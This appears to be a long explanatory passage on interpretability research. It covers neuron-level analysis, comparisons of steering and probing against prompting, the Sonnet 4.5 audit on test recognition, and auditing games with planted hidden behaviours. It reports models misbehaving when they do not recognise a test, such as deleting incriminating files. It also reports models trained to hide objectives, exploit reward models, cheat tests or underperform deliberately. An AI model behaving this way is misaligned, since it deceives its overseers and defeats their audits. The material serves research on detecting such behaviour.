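The figures also depend on the cut-off below which a researcher ignores an activation. Cammarata describes a neuron that responds to the Titanic and, more weakly, to other voyages and steam engines. If it reached 10 on the Titanic, 4 on other voyages and 1 on steam engines, a cut-off of 5 would count only the Titanic, while a cut-off of 0.5 would count all three. Among strong activations in small samples that he examined more closely, Cammarata puts the share without arbitrary mixtures at about 97%. He warns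 against treating any such score as precise.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), came out the following month and tested whether the weak activations matter. Setting each token's weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. This is some reason to concentrate on strong activations, although Bushnaq's warning about small rises in loss applies here too.

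Tigges and colleagues then studied what each neuron does within circuits. Most neurons had one function, or one far more important than the rest, but the researchers accept that some are genuinely polysemantic. Finally, they had AI agents write a short description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways.

- A judge model used the description to decide whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
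- A model used the description to estimate the neuron's activation token by token. When the researchers removed the neuron and put these estimates in its place, they repaired 73% of the repairable damage, in the range where the neuron is strongly active.
- Agents wrote text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The last result is impressive, because a vague description would be little help in writing such text. The 95% is easier to overrate, because random text rarely resembles what activates a neuron. A description as loose as "places in the western United States" might therefore pass as accurate for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. And when a neuron rarely activates, even an accurate judge can be wrong about most of the passages it picks out. If 3% of passages activated the neuron and the judge were right 95% of the time on both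 kinds of passage, only about 37% of the passages it picked out would activate the neuron.

### What the critics dispute

Cammarata's essay attracted attention outside the field. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or working with Goodfire. Goodfire therefore has a commercial interest in whether people need to understand a model's internals to work well with it.

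Other researchers were divided at first. MIT Technology Review reported that one called the essay the year's most important AI paper, while Chris Potts of Stanford thought it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture. Potts, Hilton and Nanda reacted before the companion paper supplied more measurements.

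Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% don't directly contradict each other. A researcher could give every neuron a reasonable label and still not know how thousands of them combine to produce an answer. Cammarata says it is an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested the sparsity result more specifically. It pointed out that Tigges and colleagues' figures came from one model, a mixture of experts. Such a model divides its MLPs into many blocks and uses only some of them for each token, so it already leaves out most of its neurons before anyone sets the weak ones to zero. Tigges and colleagues had kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen blocks and had not changed one block that is always in use.

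inneratom-ai allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss in 23 open models and measured how many neurons each one needed. In the Gemma 3 family, whose models use all their neurons for every token, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has so many more neurons that the number it needed per token was about 20 times higher. If a model as big as Llama 3.1 8B needed 20% of its neurons, that would be about 92,000 for each token. Qwen3-32B, the source of Cammarata's 90%, also uses all its neurons, so its weaker activations may be harder to dismiss than those in the companion paper. These counts leave open whether the neurons are legible. They do suggest that a full account of one token gets longer as models grow.

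Whether a neuron seems to represent one concept or several unrelated ones can also depend on what researchers measure. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds to a question about password-cracking software and to another about the author of a Gospel. In both cases the neuron adds "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle, though the inputs look unrelated. They found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

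Facts usually depended on many neurons, but the neurons involved mostly represented related concepts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap also found that steering a model with single neurons works about as well as steering it with trained methods. Single neurons are usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, however. This work comes from Anthropic's fellows programme, so the evidence for studying neurons no longer comes only from Goodfire.

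Researchers still have reason to be cautious about labels. *Rethinking Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models* re-examined neurons that earlier researchers had linked to particular kinds of fact, such as where someone was born. Selecting neurons by a different internal signal produced a different set. Different kinds of fact also shared neurons, even when the facts weren't about the same people or things.

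Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, suggests how both accounts could be partly right. She expects superposition in the residual stream, the running sum that carries results between layers, but not in the MLP neurons. Compression is much more necessary in the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, information has to pass between 458,752 neurons through a vector of only 4,096 numbers. She argues that superposition in the neurons as well would cause too much interference. She adds that when Bushnaq and colleagues split a small model's MLP matrices into components, they found fewer active components than neurons.

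If Linsefors is right, researchers could interpret the MLPs neuron by neuron but would still need features to interpret the vectors that pass between layers. Attention heads take those vectors as input, and Goel and colleagues found the cause of Claude's wrong answers in attention.

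## Do white-box methods beat prompting and fine-tuning on the same task?

White-box methods have mostly done worse than prompting at changing what a model writes. They do better at detecting something in a text, where the linear probe, one of the simplest white-box methods, is hard to beat. SAEs and circuit tracing have done worse in these tests, but researchers built both partly to find things that nobody had listed in advance, which most of the tests don't measure.

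### What makes a comparison fair

Suppose the shop wants its assistant to stop giving legal advice. An engineer finds a steering vector that cuts the rate of legal advice in risky conversations from 30% to 10%, but a colleague cuts it to 4% by adding one sentence to the prompt instead. The added sentence is the baseline, the simpler method that a new one must beat to be worth using.

A fair comparison also gives both methods the same limits on attempts, labelled examples, queries to the model and running costs. If the engineer tries 20 strengths for the vector and the colleague tries one prompt, the vector's best score will be partly luck, as would the best score from ten prompts. Similarly, a method trained on 1,000 labelled requests has an advantage over one given only a description of the task.

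*Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., 2025), by interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind, explains why the team wanted such tests. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't check an SAE's features against one. The team reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already help with something today. The task had to be describable without mentioning interpretability.

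Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) describe a less obvious flaw in such comparisons in *Pando*, which they call the "elicitation confounder". An investigator may use a white-box tool to work out a model's hidden rule while also questioning the model. If the model would have revealed the rule to anyone who asked, the tool gets credit for what the questioning found. A fair test gives a second investigator the same questions and answers without the tool.

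### Steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) compared the main ways of making a model bring a chosen concept into its replies. It used two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion weights, and lists of 500 concepts, such as "terms related to apple trees". The model received an ordinary instruction, and its reply had to follow the instruction and include the concept.

The trained methods learned each concept from 144 example replies, half of which contained it. For prompting, GPT-4o-mini wrote an instruction telling the model to include the concept. An LLM judge then gave each reply 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, for following the instruction and for fluency, and the benchmark combined the three marks with a harmonic mean:

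score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A reply with marks of 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5. A zero on any measure makes the whole score zero. Steering fails when it is too weak for the concept to appear, or so strong that the model writes about apple trees and ignores the question.

| Method | What it changes | Average score (out of 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, using small trained matrices | 0.741 |
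| Full fine-tuning | All the weights | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Weights, using small trained matrices | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, using one trained vector | 0.543 |
| SAE | Activations, using one feature's direction | 0.165 |

LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains relatively few numbers. It leaves a weight matrix unchanged, trains two thin matrices and adds their product to the original. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, a typical small version trains 32,768 numbers instead of 16.8 million. LoReFT is a white-box method because it applies a similar idea to activations, and it beat both kinds of fine-tuning. Prompting, which needed no training, beat every other method.

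The SAE's replies scored 0.165 on average. The lowest possible score above zero is 1, which a reply gets for three marks of 1, so more than five in six of the replies scored zero.

Inaccurate labels may explain part of the SAEs' poor result. The test took its concepts from automatic descriptions of SAE features, then steered the model with the feature whose description matched. If the description was wrong, the SAE failed even if the feature did something useful. Wu, Arora and colleagues raise this caveat.

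Arad, Mueller and Belinkov found in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) that most features are good either at detecting a concept in the input or at producing it in the output, and only a few are good at both. For example, a feature that is active on the word "Paris" might help the model predict what comes after "Paris" without making it mention the city. Descriptions based on the passages that activate a feature don't capture its effect on the output. When they kept only features with a measurable effect on the output, the SAE's scores on the larger Gemma model nearly tripled. At one layer, SAEs then scored higher than every other method that edits activations, and at another they reached 90.7% of the best such method's score.

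In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) relabelled SAE features using posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each feature, they measured how much of a post it was active on and looked for the tag that best matched this activity. They then steered with the features from the 50 best matches. On several forums, steering with these features scored about the same as LoRA did in AxBench, but prompting still did better.

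That comparison favors the SAE, because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the concepts for which it had a good feature and took LoRA's score from the original benchmark, which used other concepts. LoRA would probably have scored higher on the new concepts too. Prompting did, perhaps because "baseball" is easier to understand than many automatic descriptions. Their result is better evidence that bad labels had lowered SAEs' scores than that SAEs now match fine-tuning. They also found that once the labels were good, selecting features by their effect on the output raised the score only modestly, so it isn't clear how much each remedy contributes.

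Another group changed how the steering vector learns. Most methods in AxBench had learned to imitate replies that contained the concept. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained on pairs of replies to the same instruction, one with the concept and one without. When the software adds the vector *w*, the reply with the concept should become the more likely of the two. When the software removes the vector's direction, the plain reply should. The removal works like this:

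*h*′ = *h* − [ReLU(*h* · *w*) / ‖*w*‖²] *w*

If *h* is (3, 1) and *w* is (1, 0), the result is (0, 1). If *h* is (−3, 1), the result is still (−3, 1), because the activation doesn't point towards the concept.

On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion weights, this training beat the earlier kinds and substantially narrowed the gap with prompting, but did not close it. Wu, Yu and colleagues also tested whether the methods could keep a concept out of the replies while the user tried to get it in, and the steered models held up against attacks that defeated a written instruction. This makes sense, since a user can argue with an instruction in the prompt but has no direct way to turn off the software's change to the activations. This is probably the best argument so far for steering if a company runs its own model and expects hostile users.

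Jørgensen and Hansen suggest that prompting may be an unfair comparison, because the model's makers trained it to follow instructions. That is a reasonable complaint for someone studying what activations represent, but it doesn't matter to someone building with the model, since that training is already included. Jørgensen and Hansen themselves describe steering with features as "controlled damage" and consider it less useful in production.

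### Detecting

Smith and colleagues chose detection because they expected SAEs to have an advantage there. They wanted a probe that could detect whether a user intended harm, even when the request took a form absent from the probe's training data. An ordinary linear probe uses every number in the activation vector, so it can pick up accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe that uses only a few SAE features should be less prone to this, and its features should correspond to the concepts that matter.

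Smith and colleagues trained probes on 4,046 prompts for Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 prompts of other kinds. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, a piece of text meant to trick the model into complying, and the test used different jailbreaks from the training set. They also made harmful-looking requests harmless by changing the task, for example by asking how many words a dangerous request contained (in training) or asking for it in capital letters (in the test).

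The ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect, including on the new kinds of prompt. A probe that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit its training examples. A probe that used about 20 features fit them and did well on similar prompts, but did clearly worse on the new kinds. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of the activations, so the probe could use everything the SAE had kept. This probe did significantly worse on the new prompts than one trained on the original activations, so the SAE had evidently lost information about harmful intent. They couldn't tell whether the SAE had missed a concept that the model has, or whether the model has no single concept of harmful intent and a linear probe combines many smaller ones.

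The SAE did help by revealing that the harmful and harmless training prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. Smith and colleagues corrected this before the comparison. They admit that the correction slightly favoured the linear probe, which might otherwise have relied on the brackets, and they think they could have found the problem without an SAE. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) support this guess in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, where simpler methods found such faults about as well. In their follow-up post, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they report that SAE probes did not consistently win in difficult conditions either, and they warn that an SAE that reconstructs activations more accurately may be no better at practical tasks.

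After these results, the DeepMind team gave SAE research lower priority. But the linear probe that won is also a white-box method, so the results aren't evidence against using activations. Simple white-box methods also did best on AxBench's detection task, which tested whether each method could recognise a concept in a text. One of them uses the same difference of averages that often serves as a steering vector, and measures how far a new text's activations point in that direction.

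Probes also take very little compute. On Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe needs 4,096 multiplications per token, while the model itself needs roughly eight billion. Having a second LLM of the same size read every conversation would roughly double the compute. Smith and colleagues expect probes to be useful for monitoring the most capable models. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is reward hacking, meaning it gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. An outside comparison with monitors that only read the transcript would be more persuasive than the company's own account.

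A probe needs labeled examples to learn from. Shone and Dunlap asked whether a model's own neurons could be used without any. Each MLP neuron adds a fixed vector to the running sum, multiplied by the neuron's activation, so it can serve as a detector and a steering vector already learned in training. Either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons, based on the passages that activated each neuron most, automatic descriptions of it, and its contribution to the output.

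The neurons usually did worse than trained classifiers, but they use no labels, so it is fairer to compare them with other methods that use none. At detecting harmful text, they generally beat two of these, searching for keywords and searching for similar text. A team with no labelled data might start with neurons and replace them with a probe once it has enough labelled examples. For steering, Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's vector keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers, which gives some flexibility in where to use it. The neurons steered as well as trained methods, but that doesn't make them competitive with prompting, which beat all the trained methods in AxBench.

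### Predicting a model's decisions

An auditor may want to know what rule a model follows so they can predict what it will do next. Zhong and colleagues built Pando to test whether white-box tools help with this when the model can't or won't explain itself. They created 720 models, each with a hidden rule that the researchers knew exactly.

Each rule was a decision tree. In one scenario, a model decides whether to break a safety policy given ten input fields, such as the level of oversight, whether logging is on and an estimate of the risk. Under a simple rule, the model might break the policy whenever logging is off. A more complicated rule might check the level of oversight first, then logging, then whether the risk is above 70. Zhong and colleagues used trees that depended on one to four fields. The other scenarios were about buying a car and choosing a film.

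They fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on 100,000 examples of each rule and kept only models that followed it more than 95% of the time. A third of the models learned only to make the decisions. Another third also learned to explain them honestly, and the rest learned to explain them with a false rule based on fields the real rule didn't use. They trained 20 models for each combination of four field counts, three types of explanation and three scenarios, for a total of 720.

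The test then went as follows.

1. Zhong and colleagues ran a model on 100 cases and picked ten at random to show to an investigator, GPT-5.1, along with the model's decisions.
2. GPT-5.1 also received one kind of extra information about the same ten cases, or none.
3. It wrote down its best guess at the rule.
4. GPT-4.1 applied the guess to the other 90 cases, and the score was the share of the model's decisions it predicted correctly.

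The extra information could be either the model's own explanation or the output of a white-box tool. To get an explanation, the software started the reply with the model's decision and the word "because", then let the model continue for ten tokens. Among the white-box tools, the gradient shows how much a small change to each field's vectors would shift the balance between "yes" and "no". Relevance patching refines this by tracing the influence back through the layers with less noise. The logit lens applies the model's last matrix to the running sum at earlier layers, to show which tokens would be most likely if the model stopped there.

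| Information besides the ten cases | No explanations | Honest explanations | Misleading explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

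Each figure has a 90% interval of about two points either way. Every investigator saw the same cases from the same models, so the differences within a column are probably more reliable than these intervals suggest.

When the explanations were honest, asking the model worked best. It might have worked even better with a longer limit, because ten tokens aren't enough to state a rule about three or four fields. When the explanations were false, investigators who read them did slightly worse than those who saw only the ten cases, and included the false fields in their guesses more often than chance. Relevance patching was useful in all three columns because it doesn't depend on the model's explanations. SAEs, the logit lens and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit. On the models with honest explanations, investigators given circuit tracing scored more than two points lower than those given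 only the ten cases. The additional material may have distracted GPT-5.1.

In the first column, relevance patching raised the score by 4.7 points, or about four of the 90 decisions. It helped more with the first step, identifying the right fields. Zhong and colleagues measured this with a score that penalises both missed and wrongly included fields, and relevance patching raised it from 61.6% to 78.4%. But finding the fields isn't enough to predict the decisions. A tree that uses four fields has 15 branching points, and ten cases are too few to determine all the thresholds. For those trees, investigators with relevance patching predicted 60.8% of decisions correctly, and those without it predicted 57.2%. Always guessing the more common answer would get between 50% and 60% right.

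### The limit on what a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also prove a limit on how much any white-box tool could help. It uses mutual information, a measure of how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Take an investigator who already has the ten cases, the model's explanation and the new case to predict. Let *I* be the amount by which the tool's output would further reduce uncertainty about the model's decision. Then, for the best possible use of the evidence,

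gain in accuracy ≤ √(*I* / 2)

with *I* in natural units, in which complete uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is 0.69. If *I* is 0.02, the tool can add at most 10 percentage points. If the model has already explained its rule fully and honestly, *I* is zero and so is the possible gain. In that situation a perfectly accurate picture of the model's internals is worth nothing for prediction, because the investigator has the same information in words.

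The limit assumes an investigator who makes perfect use of the evidence, and GPT-5.1 doesn't. Zhong and colleagues also tried an ordinary program designed around the fact that every rule was a decision tree. It generated trees that fit the ten cases and predicted each decision by a vote among them. Without using the models' internals, it correctly predicted 77.1% of decisions for the models that gave no explanations, about two points more than GPT-5.1 did from the same cases. For the models that gave misleading explanations, it got 78.5%, about the same as relevance patching. Some of what the white-box tool contributed could therefore have come from better reasoning about the ten cases. But a real auditor wouldn't know the form of the rule, so the program is more useful as a benchmark than as a practical alternative.

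### Why gradients did better

All the white-box tools had access to the same models, so Zhong and colleagues looked into why most of them didn't help. For 80 of the car-buying models, they turned each tool's output into a score for each of five fields. Then they calculated how much of the variation in the scores was explained by which field was being scored, and how much additional variation was explained by whether that field was part of the rule.

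| Tool | Explained by which field it is | Added by whether the rule uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance patching | 3.4% | 55.5% |
| Gradient | 5.3% | 19.0% |
| Logit lens | 46.8% | 2.3% |
| SAE features chosen by gradient | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The logit lens mostly reflected what the input mentioned, such as the car's colour. A model represents the colour whether or not it affects the decision. Probes have the same limitation, because they can detect information that the model represents but doesn't use.

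A gradient can identify the activation that most affects the answer even when another activation is larger. Suppose the balance between "yes" and "no" is 4*a* + 0.1*b*, where *a* is the activation for "logging is off" and *b* is the activation for "tools are enabled", and that *a* is 1 and *b* is 5. Ranking activations by size puts the tools first. Ranking them by gradient puts logging first, because its gradient is 4 and the gradient for the tools is 0.1. Logging does matter more here, since it contributes 4 to the balance and the tools contribute 0.5.

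SAE features chosen by gradient should have had the same advantage, but they carried almost no signal. Zhong and colleagues take this to mean that SAE features don't divide up the gradient well. Labels may again have contributed to the poor result, since the researchers linked a feature to a field only if the feature's automatic description mentioned that field. The SAEs also came from an earlier project and were trained on the original Gemma models, before fine-tuning planted the rules. If a rule depended on directions that became important only through fine-tuning, the SAEs might have had no features for them.

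### An automated search for something better

The weak results might have come from clumsy use of the tools. Zhong and colleagues had Claude Code try to build a better investigator, using the car-buying models that gave no explanations. Claude Code tested 78 variants in about 25 hours for roughly $600. The humans managed the process and offered encouragement but didn't suggest methods.

| | Gradient | Relevance patching | Best investigator found |
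|---|---|---|---|
| Car buying | 76.8% | 80.7% | 82.7% |
| Other scenarios | 78.4% | 79.2% | 80.6% |
| Misleading explanations | 77.6% | 78.7% | 79.5% |

The agent improved its results by adopting relevance patching, using code to generate candidate rules, making the investigator check its guess, and presenting the data more compactly. It discarded more than 45 attempts, including several that used SAE features, attention weights and raw activations, and found no new source of useful information inside the models.

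The gain over relevance patching was 2 points on the models the agent had practised on, and 1.4 and 0.8 points on the others. Part of the 2-point gain is probably luck from keeping the best of many attempts. The two smaller gains are within the margin of error, although the improvement in identifying fields was more consistent. A more capable agent might find something this one missed, but after 78 attempts, it is less likely that the other tools failed because of a badly written prompt.

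### Small models, artificial rules and known tasks

Gemma 2 2B is very small by current standards, and few real behaviours follow a checklist of labelled fields. Zhong and colleagues argue that this makes their results more worrying, because tools that can't find a simple rule in a small model are unlikely to find a complicated one in a large model. That seems right for rules of this kind, but it is less certain for behaviour that a model acquired over its whole training, because an SAE trained on that model has a better chance of representing it.

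The investigators also couldn't choose their cases, which probably helped the white-box tools. A black-box tester would normally change one field at a time and see whether the decision changed. Doing that for ten fields in ten cases takes 100 more queries and gives much of the information that a gradient approximates. This would explain why relevance patching was about 10 points better than the cases alone when investigators had only three cases and explanations were missing or misleading, and why its lead shrank as the number of cases grew. A builder who can send thousands of queries would gain little from white-box tools, but an auditor whose queries are slow, expensive or restricted might gain more if the developer grants access to gradients.

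A more basic objection is that in all these tasks, people already know what they are looking for. AxBench names the concept, DeepMind's test labels the examples, and Pando tells investigators that one of ten listed fields must matter. With that information, people can write a prompt or train a probe, and an SAE adds little. Smith and colleagues still recommend SAEs for exploring mysterious failures, where nobody knows what to look for. Their own discovery about the brackets was a small example, though simpler methods might have found the same thing.

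Tools for this kind of exploration have also changed since the tests on SAEs. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description, so nobody has to guess a label for a feature. When agents investigated a model deliberately trained to misbehave, those with this tool did better than those using the baseline methods. Several of the researchers work on successors to SAEs at Anthropic, and one of them, Kantamneni, had led the study that found simple baselines as good as SAEs.

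## When does looking inside reveal what behaviour hides?

A behavioural test is informative only if the model would act the same way outside the test. The pre-release audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 gave reason to doubt that it would. The auditors put the model in 100 invented scenarios where it could do something wrong for its own benefit, such as deleting evidence of payments it had received. The older Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in about 11% of them, and Sonnet 4.5 in none. But according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), Sonnet 4.5 remarked in more than 80% of its responses that the scenario looked like a test.

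Anyone who read the responses could see those remarks, but it was harder to tell how the model would have behaved if it had believed the scenarios were real. The auditors could have limited their count to the responses that didn't mention a test. The model didn't misbehave in any of those either, but there were fewer than 20, so the true rate of misbehaviour in such cases could still have been 15% or more.

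### Suppressing the recognition of a test

Anthropic's researchers instead tried to make the model less likely to recognise the test. They chose 14 directions in its activations that might represent being tested. Ten were SAE features with labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The other four came from pairs of prompts, such as one that described the assistant as undergoing a test and another that described it as talking to a user. They subtracted the activations on the last token of the second prompt from those on the last token of the first. They then steered against one direction at a time, at every token.

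All 14 directions made the model mention tests less often. Some also made it misbehave, in at most 8–9% of scenarios, though most produced rates between 0% and 5%. With only 100 scenarios, the 95% interval for an 8% rate runs from about 4% to 15%. Steering with ten random SAE features of the same size produced no misbehaviour, which makes it less likely that any strong disturbance would have had the same effect.

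In one scenario, Sonnet 4.5 had been sharing a company's techniques with students, and a scan was about to expose this. The model normally refused to delete the incriminating files. When the researchers suppressed one of the internal directions linked to recognising tests, it did its routine work and then deleted the files. Its normal response hadn't mentioned a test, so recognising one may affect the model even when its output doesn't show it. But the steered model also left out the written reasoning that usually comes before such an act, and Anthropic accepts that the steering may instead have damaged its thinking.

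The effect varied a good deal between tests.

| Scenarios | Responses that mention a test | Misbehaviour, normal | Misbehaviour, recognition suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting for its own benefit (100) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% |
| Sabotaging research (50) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% |

On the first test, suppressing the model's recognition of the test brought back most of the misbehaviour seen in Sonnet 4. On the second, where Sonnet 4 had misbehaved more than 40% of the time, the steering brought back very little. Either most of the improvement was genuine, or the steered model still partly recognised the test. The financial scenarios are more reassuring because the model seldom mentioned a test there and never misbehaved.

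The experiment is fairly good evidence that recognising tests suppressed some misbehaviour. It doesn't show how often the model would misbehave in real use, because the scenarios were still artificial and the researchers tuned the steering to have as large an effect as possible without making the output incoherent. The steering directions might also have captured something about ethics along with test recognition, although neither the prompts nor the feature labels mention good or bad behaviour. The model may not have been deceiving anyone, since Anthropic suggests that noticing a test might just remind it of its principles.

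To check whether these directions matter in unsteered responses, the researchers collected 1,000 of them from an earlier version of the model, which occasionally misbehaved. Among the responses that didn't mention a test, the activity of four test-related features predicted misbehaviour only slightly better than chance. So these features explain little of why the model misbehaved in some responses and not others.

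In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda praises this work and points out how crude the method was. He credits subtracting activations on a single pair of prompts, and says that the field's attempts to reverse-engineer whole models contributed nothing. This slightly understates what SAEs contributed, because in a second set of tests, with longer conversations, one SAE feature and one direction from a prompt pair each increased several kinds of misbehaviour. Neither kind of direction explains how recognising a test changes the model's decisions, but representational knowledge was enough to show that the 0% was unreliable.

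### Auditing games

Nobody knows what hidden behaviour, if any, Sonnet 4.5 has, so its audit can't show how reliably any method finds such behaviour. Auditing games test this by having one group of researchers plant a behaviour in a model and another group try to discover it.

Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to have a hidden objective. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the training text included documents about a non-existent Oxford study of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The study supposedly showed that all reward models share 52 odd preferences, such as liking chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these and to conceal why. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that investigated the model found the hidden objective.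 It also mentions a game in which black-box access wasn't enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed on tests.

Four teams are too few to compare methods, and people can't repeat the game once they know the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used an AI agent as the auditor and built 56 models for it to investigate. Each was a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers.

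They planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, with either 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it or 40,000 documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train the models not to confess. The milder method gave the models evasive answers to imitate, and the tougher one, KTO, also penalised confessions. This produced four models for each behaviour, or 56 in total.

The auditor, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model and write its standing instructions. In most conditions it had one more tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it had to submit ten guesses, and it succeeded if any of them was right. It investigated each model 16 times with each tool, for a total of 896 investigations per tool.

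| Extra tool | Type | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with a helper model | Black-box | 58.0% |
| User sampling, with a helper model | Black-box | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | Black-box | 51.6% |
| None | Black-box | 35.5% |
| Any of those three without the helper | Black-box | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, another auditing agent | Black-box | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

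Text completion removes the chat formatting and lets the model continue raw text. In user sampling, the model writes the user's next message, which can reveal things from its training that it hides when it answers as an assistant. Prefilling forces the model to start its reply with chosen words. The helper model writes many varied inputs for one of these techniques, runs them all and returns the results. The whole advantage over chatting came from the helper model, since the same techniques were no better without it.

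The best white-box tools were a steering vector made from prompts that draw out confessions, and activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Each beat only chatting with the model on eight of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on average.

The results depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models. On models trained on documents and given the milder secrecy training, the five white-box tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for chatting alone. On models trained on conversations and given the same secrecy training, the tools made almost no difference. After KTO, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 4 points. Text completion did best on models trained on documents, reaching 86.6% in one group, perhaps because raw text resembles their training documents.

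No method worked well on the hardest models, which were trained on conversations and with KTO. On these models, nine of the 12 tools did worse than chatting alone, and the best improved on it by only about two points. This matters more to a real auditor than the overall ranking, because nobody knows which of these models a naturally deceptive model would resemble. The top-ranked black-box tools also need more control over the input than a chat window gives, so they might not be available to a customer.

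### From evidence to a verdict

One of the planted behaviours was scepticism about AI regulation, which appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On one model with this behaviour, the auditor found it in 1 of 16 attempts by chatting and in 8 of 16 with an SAE. Features related to regulation and criticism of government led the auditor to ask about AI policy, which exposed the bias. The auditor succeeded in 14 attempts with activation oracles and in 15 with two of the black-box tools that used a helper.

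Useful evidence didn't always lead the auditor to the right conclusion, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the tool-to-agent gap. One hidden behaviour was writing code that produced the expected answers to particular tests without solving the problem. The SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of programming competitions, which was a strong clue, but the auditor then asked general questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for cheating. It made similar mistakes with black-box evidence. Petri's summaries plainly described a model that became increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but the auditor mistook this for flattery.

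Sometimes the auditor hardly used a tool, and in two-thirds of the investigations where text completion was available, it never called it. In other cases, a tool distracted the auditor from better methods. For example, models steered towards honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating these false admissions.

Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards, so a stronger model or a skilled person might close some of the gap. But the gap is a reason not to judge a white-box tool by whether its output contains the answer. Someone who already knows about the planted behaviour will easily see why a feature for programming competitions matters, but an auditor sees it among thousands of other features and has to think of the right explanation.

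### Describing activations in words

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) works like an SAE but uses a paragraph of text instead of a list of features, so its output is easier to read. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues start with two copies of the model they want to study and train them together.

1. They run the original model on ordinary text and save an activation *h* from one token.
2. The first copy receives *h* in place of a word and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
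3. The second copy, which has only the early layers, reads the description and produces a vector *ĥ*. It never sees *h* or the original text.
4. Training changes the second copy to reduce the error ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖². It also rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to a small error.

The first copy initially writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as if it were a word. The researchers therefore begin by training both copies on summaries of the text, written by Claude Opus 4.5. They measure progress by

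1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²)

where *h̄* is the average activation. Guessing the average every time scores 0 and perfect rebuilding scores 1. The NLAs scored 0.3–0.4 after the summaries and 0.6–0.8 after the full training.

This procedure doesn't reward descriptions for being true or even readable, so the two copies could in principle have developed a private code. But when the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, reordered them or translated them into French, the score fell only slightly, so most of the information was in their ordinary meaning. The researchers could also change the model's behaviour by editing a description. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the description, rebuilt the activations from the original and edited descriptions, and used the difference to steer the model.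 It switched to a mouse-related rhyme about half the time.

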